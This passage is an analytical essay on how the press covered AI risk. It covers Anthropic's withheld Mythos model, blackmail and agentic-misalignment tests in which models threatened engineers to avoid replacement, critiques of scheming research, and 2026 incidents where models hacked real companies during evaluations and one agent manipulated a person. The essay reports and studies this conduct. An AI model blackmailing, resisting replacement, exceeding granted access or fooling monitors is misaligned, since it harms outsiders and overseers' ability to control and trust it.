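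Some independent commentators approved of the decision. Willison (2026) gave his opinion in the title *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*. The Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) called the process "public-spirited".

Platformer's columnist told readers that his fiancé worked at Anthropic. Partly for that reason, and partly because AI companies' ominous statements can sound like marketing, he asked outside security experts what they thought. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called the project "a big deal, and really necessary". He expected that in about six months, models anyone can download would catch up at finding flaws. Six months later, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, could nearly match Mythos at exploiting flaws.

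### What outsiders could check in April

Anthropic described a few of the flaws in detail, since the makers of the software had already repaired them. It could not safely describe the rest because 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. For many of these, Anthropic published a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document, in this case a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written the document by April.

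Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of the 2023 taskforce, also tested Mythos independently, with early access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. In another test, Mythos had to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step job that the testers thought would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished.

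The institute acknowledged that it could not say how Mythos would do against a well-defended target, because nobody was defending the simulated network and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation. A newer version completed both simulations when the institute tested it in May, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

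An article in Scientific American used all this within a couple of weeks of the announcement. It reported the test results and their limits. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the results to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. He thought Mythos was a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology said that a large fraction of cybersecurity professors saw "pretty much more of the same". He also pointed out that security companies and security chiefs at large firms have good reason to stress the worst case. Some of Anthropic's partners sell security products, and Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic, so they had a financial interest in the project they praised.

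### Release in June and the marketing charge

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to paying customers. Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic, explained the company's decision in a CNBC interview reprinted in Low (2026). She said new safeguards blocked answers in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and she thought the model would now do far more good than harm.

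As a safeguard, Anthropic could pass risky-looking requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. It also did this with some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the customer. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these switches visible. It would still make them, partly because its terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing ones, so this use of the safeguard also protected the company's business.

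Critics took the release as proof that the warning had been marketing. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had written about driverless cars' moral choices, noticed the three names on the GPT-2 announcement and accused those people of "running literally the same play for seven years: scare, hype, release". He added that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the warning. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the writer says he sympathizes with people who see the company's warnings as scaremongering for marketing, though he found Fable very impressive.

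The release is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic had already said in its April announcement that it wanted to offer models of this class to everyone once its safeguards could block the most dangerous output. It also never gave everyone the abilities it had warned about. In October, security professionals still had to apply and qualify to use the models with fewer blocks.

The overlap in names also has an innocent explanation. People who sincerely believed in holding back risky models in 2019 would probably do so again in 2026. Anthropic was growing so fast that it is hard to say what the warning added to its valuation. Its annualised revenue had risen from about $9 billion in December to about $30 billion in April, and investors would have noticed that even without Mythos. Still, the company was heading for a public share sale, and a reputation for having the most powerful model probably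 helped.

Amodei gave his fullest reply in October, while answering a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI in a dispute over a leaked AI safety bill. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the nine decisions that Amodei said had made AI safer to Anthropic's disadvantage. One was to delay the general release of Mythos. Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, and Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

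Amodei's argument has some force, since a company that can sell the best model on the market usually does so. But he may overstate the cost, because AI companies normally test a model for some weeks before releasing it, and Anthropic would not have sold Mythos for all four months. The cost also does not show that the company had no interest in publicity. Some people who believed the warning thought Anthropic should have recruited its partners quietly and let the AI Security Institute announce the results. But companies outside the project also needed to know they would have to repair their software faster, and after the leak Anthropic could hardly have kept the model secret.

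### How much better Mythos was

Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic in April who thought the model "smells overhyped", because outsiders could not try it or see how much people had helped it. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, criticised Friedman's column. He also said on his podcast that there was no evidence yet that the model was a larger leap than earlier releases.

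Two months later, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting it, two skills that most of the coverage had treated as one. Exploiting a flaw to break into a system can take several steps and a lot of ingenuity. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had worried mainly about exploitation.

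Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which test the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, into a single score. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend for the best models since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months, and even the low end is a real jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was just as good as Mythos. Epoch AI's explanation is that some of their figures came from an early version of Mythos, and that both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

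The evidence on finding flaws is much harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase doesn't show how good Mythos is at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing had also paid for an enormous amount of searching.

People who used Mythos reported different results. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought it was as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

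AISLE, a security start-up, showed that even small, free models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. But AISLE had first picked out the relevant code, and critics replied that knowing where to look is the hard part. AISLE answered that small models are cheap enough to search everywhere. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious. It adds that the model's abilities "aren’t just 'hype'" and that wide access to them would force everyone to repair software much faster.

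The most alarmed coverage was right that something important had happened but often wrong about what it was. Thousands of newly found flaws made a better headline, but there was stronger evidence for the model's skill at exploiting them. Rob Wiblin, who had made an alarmed explainer video within days of the announcement, took up the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and put his answer at "50/50".

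### Why the same headline fitted both

The headline "too dangerous to release" was roughly accurate in both 2019 and 2026, because it describes a company's decision and both companies did hold a model back. But readers could not learn from it that the case for worrying was much stronger in 2026.

One difference between the models is how much each added to what people could already do. Anyone can write a fake news story or pay someone a few dollars to write one, and GPT-2's users still had to throw away its bad attempts. Very few people can turn an obscure flaw in a computer system into a working attack, so a model that can do this gives criminals something they would struggle to buy. Reporters in either year could have asked what the model added without having access to it.

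Reporters also had different evidence in the two years. In 2019 several tried GPT-2 themselves and wrote entertaining articles about it, but no independent body had measured how dangerous it was. In 2026 hardly any reporters could use Mythos, though they soon had a government institute's results, which were far more useful for judging the warning.

It is easier to judge in hindsight whether GPT-2 was dangerous than whether Mythos was. OpenAI eventually released the full GPT-2 to everyone without restrictions, and very little happened. Anthropic has never done that with Mythos. Marcus pointed out in June that the world had not ended, but that is also what we would expect if the partners repaired their software in time. People still disagree about the Y2K bug for the same reason. A company that withholds a model can always take credit for harm that never comes, so reporters need something they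 can check later. Anthropic gave them the hashes and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what the project had repaired.

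## The 2025 blackmail test and its headlines

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published a paper on chatbots that bargained with each other over books, hats and balls. Each bot had private values for the items and scored points for the deal it got. When the researchers let two bots keep learning from each other, the bots stopped using normal English, because they earned points only for good deals and not for grammar. One bot repeated "to me" again and again.

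By the end of July, newspapers in several countries were reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI that had invented its own language, some with headlines about panicking engineers. Dhruv Batra, a researcher on the project, called the coverage clickbait and irresponsible. The team wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so it had changed the training to keep their English intact, and Batra pointed out that researchers change the settings of experiments all the time. Reporters could have checked the story against the team's paper, which had explained the problem six weeks earlier.

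In May 2025 reporters wrote that an AI model had blackmailed an engineer. It was another story about a machine that seemed to rebel in a laboratory, but this time the alarming word, "blackmail," came from the company that ran the test.

### Blackmail or replacement

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a system card, a document of about 120 pages on the model's abilities and safety tests. The *System Card* (2025) has a short subsection headed "Opportunistic blackmail", and Willison quotes its main passage.

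The testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values, and more often when they implied that its values were different.

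When the model had other ways to argue for its survival, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision, it strongly preferred them. The testers therefore designed the scenario so that it could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The model chose blackmail in 84% of these runs, but that figure can't be used to estimate how often Claude would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. Anthropic judged that such behaviour appeared only in exceptional circumstances and released the model.

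In June the company published *Agentic Misalignment*, a larger study of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. The title refers to AI systems that work on their own and deliberately do harm nobody asked for. In the main scenario, a model handles email at an invented company and learns that an executive plans to shut the model down that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12% of runs, in a version of the scenario adapted for it.

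When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, none of the models they tried resorted to blackmail. Telling models not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not end it. In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test.

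The researchers stated the study's limits plainly. They had seen no such behaviour in real use. Their test forced models to choose between failure and harm, and it placed the incriminating emails close together, where a model could hardly miss them. They also thought some models might have treated the scenario as role play.

### How reporters told it

The engineer in the blackmail test was fictional, and most reporters made this clear somewhere in the article. Fortune (2025), for example, wrote of a "fictional test" and a "pretend company". The headlines were less careful. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* explains in the text that the test was fictional, but the target was an invented employee of an invented company, so "its creators" is wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) makes a similar mistake by describing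 the emails as fictional messages about the model's creators. The Decoder reported as fact in its headline that Claude had blackmailed an engineer.

Reporters varied more in how they handled the rate. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* was among the most careful, quoting the instruction about long-term consequences and explaining how the rate depended on the new system's values. The Decoder also mentions the condition about similar values. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* puts "84% of rollouts" in the headline without any conditions, which makes blackmail sound like the model's normal behaviour. Ynetnews reports that the model had "no ethical alternatives", which explains more than the percentage does.

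An outside expert could have helped readers judge the result. PC Gamer's headline also quotes an independent evaluator that found more strategic deception in Claude than in any other leading model it had studied. But the quotation comes from Anthropic's system card and describes an early version of the model. Five weeks later, Urbain (2025) consulted outsiders for an AFP report. One of them, Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong, proposed holding AI agents legally responsible for accidents and crimes.

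That is a very large remedy to draw from a fictional blackmail scenario. Axios was more measured, reporting that Anthropic had added safeguards to the model and that the risk rating behind them was largely about nuclear and biological weapons. Few readers learned what they could do themselves. The June study had practical advice for companies, which a reporter could have passed on in two sentences. It suggested, for example, having a person approve any action that can't be undone and thinking about which information an AI agent needs.

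As with the 2009 Asilomar story, people left out the conditions when they retold this one. In July 2025 the legal scholar Peter Salib summarised the June study for Lawfare in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025). The subtitle mentions simulations but describes AI systems blackmailing "their human users" or letting them die. The scenario with a death involved a fictional executive trapped in a server room, and the researchers called it extremely contrived.

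Geoffrey Hinton went further that month. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he told an audience at the Royal Institution in London about a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. "This has already happened," he said. He was apparently retelling a 2024 test by the safety organisation Apollo Research, in which the testers had instructed the model to pursue its goal at all costs. The server was part of a simulation, so nothing had escaped. Hinton had signed the 2023 extinction statement and had no company to promote. In this case an expert, rather than a journalist, made a test sound like a real event.

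Anthropic published the May result on the day it launched the model. The story could have worked as criti-hype, because a machine that plots to survive sounds clever. But Anthropic also wanted businesses to trust Claude with their email, and a story about blackmail was unlikely to persuade them. No investment or contract is known to have resulted from the headlines.

### What a forced choice can show

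The test shows that a model may do something seriously harmful without being told to, despite training meant to prevent this. One clear case is enough to establish that. Similarly, engineers crash a car into a wall to see what happens to the passengers, not to estimate how often people drive into walls.

Critics complained that the scenario was too artificial. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the main problem with an unrealistic test is that the model may recognise it as a test and behave better than usual. If it behaves badly anyway, he thinks that is worse news than bad behaviour in a realistic setting. His argument assumes that a model which recognises the test will try to look good, but it might instead play the villain because that seems to fit the story.

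This second possibility is hard to rule out. Emails about a doomed AI and an engineer's affair read like the first half of a thriller, and a language model may just be continuing the story. Anthropic's researchers accept that this probably explains much of the behaviour. They still don't want a model that commits blackmail whenever its surroundings look like fiction, because a company that had given such a model access to its email would be harmed whether or not the model was continuing a story.

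One critic rewrote the scenario to resemble an ordinary change of software supplier, to see how much the result depended on the details. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but in about half of them it tried to prevent its replacement, which the critic found more alarming than Anthropic's own result. When the critic then changed the instruction that told the model to consider what its situation meant for its goals, the results were very different. Much of the apparent will to survive depended on that one sentence in the prompt, and few news reports mentioned that Anthropic's test had a similar one.

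*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes how Anthropic trained the behaviour away. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports the company's view that the model had mostly learned it from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". If this is right, decades of stories about murderous computers helped to produce the blackmail, and news coverage of the blackmail may have added more text of this kind to the internet.

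The Next Web (2026) reports that the new training material included stories about AI characters who face similar pressure, behave well and give their reasons. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has had a perfect score on the test. That is progress, but neither a perfect score nor a bad one in a famous scenario shows what the model would do elsewhere.

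In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that newer models from several companies failed in other ways, including by secretly sabotaging a research project and helping with fraud. They stress that "these are not real-world incidents". They also advise caution about the failure rates they report, because they deliberately searched for scenarios in which models misbehave.

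### Apes, sign language and scheming

Twelve researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute published the most thorough criticism of such tests in July 2025. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings, and the press was enchanted. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to prove the same thing with a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed videos of his sessions and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumbled, repetitive request for an orange. After Terrace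 published his results in 1979, funders withdrew from the field.

Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has some of the same faults, including a reliance on anecdotes. Their example is a well-known story in which GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely told him it was blind. *The New York Times* used the story in an article on how AI could destroy humanity. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

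They also object that a menacing cover story can make an ordinary result look frightening. Nobody worries if an assistant told to recommend one dessert wavers after learning that another is better. But if it wavers between instructions to finish its sums and to shut itself down, researchers may report that it resists being switched off. A good experiment would compare the two cases.

The critics apply this to the blackmail study. They argue that because its designers blocked the model's other options and put it under strong pressure, the result shows that models can produce such behaviour but shows "relatively little" about how inclined they are to. They also dislike the description of models as "willing" to cause harm. An actor can play a gangster convincingly without showing us anything about how he treats his friends.

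Researchers whose work was criticized welcomed much of the criticism. They agreed that claims about how often a model misbehaves need proper comparisons. But they objected to the suggestion that they had admitted only in an appendix how artificial the blackmail scenario was, since they had said so prominently all along. The June study also included the kind of comparison the critics wanted, with runs that had neither a threat nor a conflict of goals.

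They defended their use of such language. They replied that if a model plays a character, it makes sense to talk about what the character wants, because users deal with the character, and that most readers would struggle with a paper that avoided such words. Some evidence suggests that the wording matters less than its critics fear. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed the answers of 815 Americans who had read several pages about AI. Some read texts that described AI systems in human terms, and others read nearly the same texts without those terms. The human terms made little or no difference to readers' views on losing control of AI or on its effects on society. A further group read articles that warned of disaster, and that group's views did shift. The experiment tested a single reading session, so years of headlines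 about scheming machines might still have an effect.

Summerfield and colleagues say they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously. They accept that their comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI models keep getting more capable. A year after their paper, their institute declared a security incident.

### Break-ins at real companies

The blackmail scenario was fictional, but real incidents followed in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an incident that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations.

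In early August, CNN published *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, *The Indian Express* (2026) ran the headline *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

The companies had been testing how well their models could hack, normally by having them attack practice targets. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by the outside firm that ran its test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic describes a similar mistake and adds a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. In all four incidents, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did.

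In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5, a later relative of the model Anthropic had withheld in April, published harmful software where real programmers could install it. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic had accepted such statements and blamed the incidents mainly on faulty test setups. By September it had changed its mind and admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Summerfield and colleagues had warned against this kind of inference.

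Anthropic reached its new view by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and altering the evidence in front of it. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the invented target. A third, unreleased model stopped its attack once it worked out that the target was real, though in most reruns it kept going.

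The AI Security Institute's incident was stranger. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted against real people and organisations during the institute's tests. One agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code, which was an attempt to manipulate a real person, though not blackmail. Anthropic notes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

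Reporters handled these events better than the blackmail test in one respect, which is that their headlines often mentioned the test conditions. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) and CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* are both accurate. Ortutay reports the institute's explanation that it had switched off some safeguards that the public versions of the models have. The popular word was "rogue", which Osmonbekov (2026) used in the headline of *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*. The word fits the agent with the false identities fairly well, but it is misleading for Anthropic's four cases, in which the testers had asked for an attack and the model attacked the wrong computers.

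Some coverage again treated the models' written reasoning as evidence of a plot. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, discusses a line from the OpenAI incident in which an agent called its activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and added "We should not." He warns that such lines make people picture a creature scheming against its makers. Anthropic's findings support his caution about taking the text literally, but also show that it can be too reassuring. When the company later tested one of its automatic monitors on the incident, the monitor failed to flag it because Mythos 5's talk of simulations was so persuasive.

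Companies and a government institute confirmed that models had harmed or tried to manipulate outsiders in these incidents, so critics can no longer dismiss the earlier stories by saying that models do harm only in made-up offices. Anthropic's first account of its own cases was also milder than the evidence. But the incidents don't confirm what frightened people most in 2025, a machine that fights for its own survival. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. It has also asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the cases.

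## The Anthropic resignation of September 2026

The break-ins were still in the news on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain, had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. By 13 September his first post had 169 million views on X. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) recalls that a friend who reports on arts and culture asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

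### What Coxon wrote

Coxon made the announcement in seven short posts, which Revkin (2026) reprints in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, and self-improvement is the process behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Coxon expects systems that can "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight" and acquire power and resources.

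In his most quoted sentence, he writes that AI's developers "earnestly believe" that by the end of the decade their technology "could kill us all". He adds that this is not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

Coxon also explains why people at OpenAI and Anthropic keep building it. He thinks many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have, but believe nobody else will act responsibly and so they must build it first. Coxon calls this a "hubristic gamble". He hopes American companies will agree to slow down together, and he thinks preventing a global race may require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In the last post, he asks other researchers to call for different conditions.

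Coxon gave more of his reasons to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) the next day. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the race to make companies cut corners. He said models now routinely notice when someone is testing them, which was also a problem in the blackmail study. He also cited the recent break-ins, one of which he had mentioned in his posts.

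These are reasons to think that a company could lose control of an AI system, but they don't explain how everyone would then die, or why it might happen by 2030. On those points Coxon mainly reported what his colleagues believed, and some of them soon confirmed his account.

### Why this resignation spread

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) prints his public reply to Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

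Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, to much smaller audiences. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) thinks this resignation drew more attention because of the replies. The companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations, but this time the head of alignment agreed and gave a number.

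In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) argues that the story spread because Americans, already angry about data centres and electricity bills, were ready to believe the worst of AI companies. He also cites the "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a cycle in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and then repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

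The audience was also smaller than some reports suggested. Fortune (2026) wrote that the posts reached "more than 100 million people overnight", but X counts views, and one person can account for several.

Coxon helped generate the publicity. He told CNN that he had first meant only to quit, then decided his resignation should be useful. He gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive, which according to paddo appeared 18 minutes before his first post. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* lists interviews with *Wired*, *Time* and Axios within about a day. This is seeding of an ordinary kind, since people who leave a job to make a point usually tell a reporter first.

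Some critics suspected a larger campaign. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) describes what "appears to be a coordinated effort" by people who share beliefs about the far future. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that Coxon asked safety groups to amplify his posts, and calls the affair "opportunistic media coordination". But he thinks Coxon was sincere and that nobody involved expected the story to grow so large. No one has produced evidence that a company or a donor paid for it.

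Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. That month he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which had not become law by December. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that President Trump had called the risks a "hoax", but on 29 September he had AI companies sign voluntary commitments at the White House. It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused, because more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked the government in July to support "deliberately pacing" AI development, after OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment.

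### What reporters did with the 10%

A reporter who hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could ask what the figure is based on, how AI would do it and who disagrees. Coverage of the resignation addressed these questions unevenly.

Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon on CNN the day after the first post. According to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), Coxon said that today's AI does not threaten civilisation, but that he is frightened by how fast it is improving itself. Cooper asked whether the companies' calls for regulation were "lip service", and Coxon replied that the companies were "begging to be regulated". Cooper's question about the companies' sincerity was fair, but viewers couldn't learn from an answer to it whether the danger was real.

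TMZ also reported that Coxon himself believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade unless governments regulated it. In his post, he had attributed the belief to the people building AI and had not mentioned regulation as a condition.

On PBS, Geoff Bennett discussed the warning with Amrith Ramkumar, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who had written the exclusive. PBS News Hour titled the segment *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), but Coxon had accused Anthropic's staff of understanding the risks well and racing anyway, which is arguably worse. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) quotes him as saying that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*. Coxon made this comparison himself, whereas reporters had added it to their stories in 2009 and 2015.

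Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) covered the numbers in more detail than most. It reported that Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, that Elon Musk has put the chance as high as 20%, and that Dario Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". It explained that inside an AI company such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

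But the figures don't measure the same thing. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include disasters that most people survive. *Fortune*'s Lichtenberg describes Hinton's estimate as the chance of a catastrophe, while Axios describes it as the chance of extinction. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, while "the end of the decade" in Coxon's post means about 2030, so Hubinger could call Coxon correct without agreeing with his date. A list like this can make four people seem to agree on a forecast when they may have had different events in mind.

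Axios also compared Hubinger to a safety chief at Boeing who tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison explains why outsiders were horrified. But an aircraft maker can base its estimate on test flights and decades of accident records, whereas no such data exist for extinction, and Hubinger called his figure a personal view.

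A personal estimate can still be a reasoned one, and its parts are more useful than the total. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula for risk:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

For a flood, the hazard is the chance of high water, the exposure is the value of the houses by the river, and the vulnerability is the share of that value the water would destroy. For extinction, the exposure is every human life. Benthall complains that the hazard is identified only as "AI", which is too vague to support a calculation.

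Splitting the forecast into steps can make it more precise. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company builds superintelligence by 2036, a 40% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that this kills everyone. Multiplying these gives 10%. Someone who puts the first chance at only 20% but is certain that people would lose control also arrives at 10%, if the third estimate stays the same. These numbers are invented, but they show what a reporter could learn by asking about each step. A person who thinks control is achievable but likely to fail might want more safety research, while a person who is certain it would fail would want nobody to build superintelligence.

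Axios describes three dangers that could lead to the deaths. People could use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. An AI system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. Or AI could improve itself faster than people could follow. Only the weapons are an obvious way to kill large numbers of people. Axios also quotes Paul Christiano, a researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board. He expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and that "most people could die", though he does not say that everyone would.

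### The people who disagreed

Informed disagreement was easy for reporters to find. In his newsletter, Lambert calls the chance of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing". He takes other AI disasters seriously, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, and thinks AI companies don't watch their models closely enough.

Lambert disagrees with Anthropic's researchers mainly about self-improvement. They see that AI already helps to build AI and is superhuman in some fields, such as mathematics, and they expect these gains to compound until the models surpass people at all the relevant work. Lambert replies that people still have to decide what to build and who gets the computers, which slows everything down. He also thinks that models remain weak in intuition and creativity, and that faster research will not automatically fix this. He grants that the insiders have repeatedly been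 right about AI's progress, but doesn't think this guarantees that their next forecast is right.

Lambert had argued that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were doing what people told them to, by means nobody had foreseen. One of his readers answered that the break-in had shown a loss of control without any self-improvement, and that Lambert's argument was little comfort because anyone who uses AI widely enough will at some point give it mistaken or malicious instructions. Their exchange deals with the substance of Coxon's warning better than most of the interviews did. Lambert supports open models and worries that the panic will lead to restrictions on them, so he has a stake in the argument too.

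Other sceptics were less patient. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the claim "absolutely preposterous" and recommends a piece that Gary Marcus had addressed to Anderson Cooper. Newport found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than Coxon's posts. In the title of his response, he accused the company of threatening to kill billions of people, which turns a forecast into a threat and is at least as frightening as anything Coxon wrote.

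Each of these critics would have given an audience a reason to doubt the 10% figure. Anonymous surveys of AI researchers would also have been a better guide to opinion in the field than the views of a few famous people.

### Complaints about the coverage

The summary of *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, by the *Irish Times* columnist Hugh Linehan (2026), makes the general complaint mildly: "Media coverage of the AI debate leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". Some answers were unavailable because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2036, but reporters could have asked Hubinger how he reached his number.

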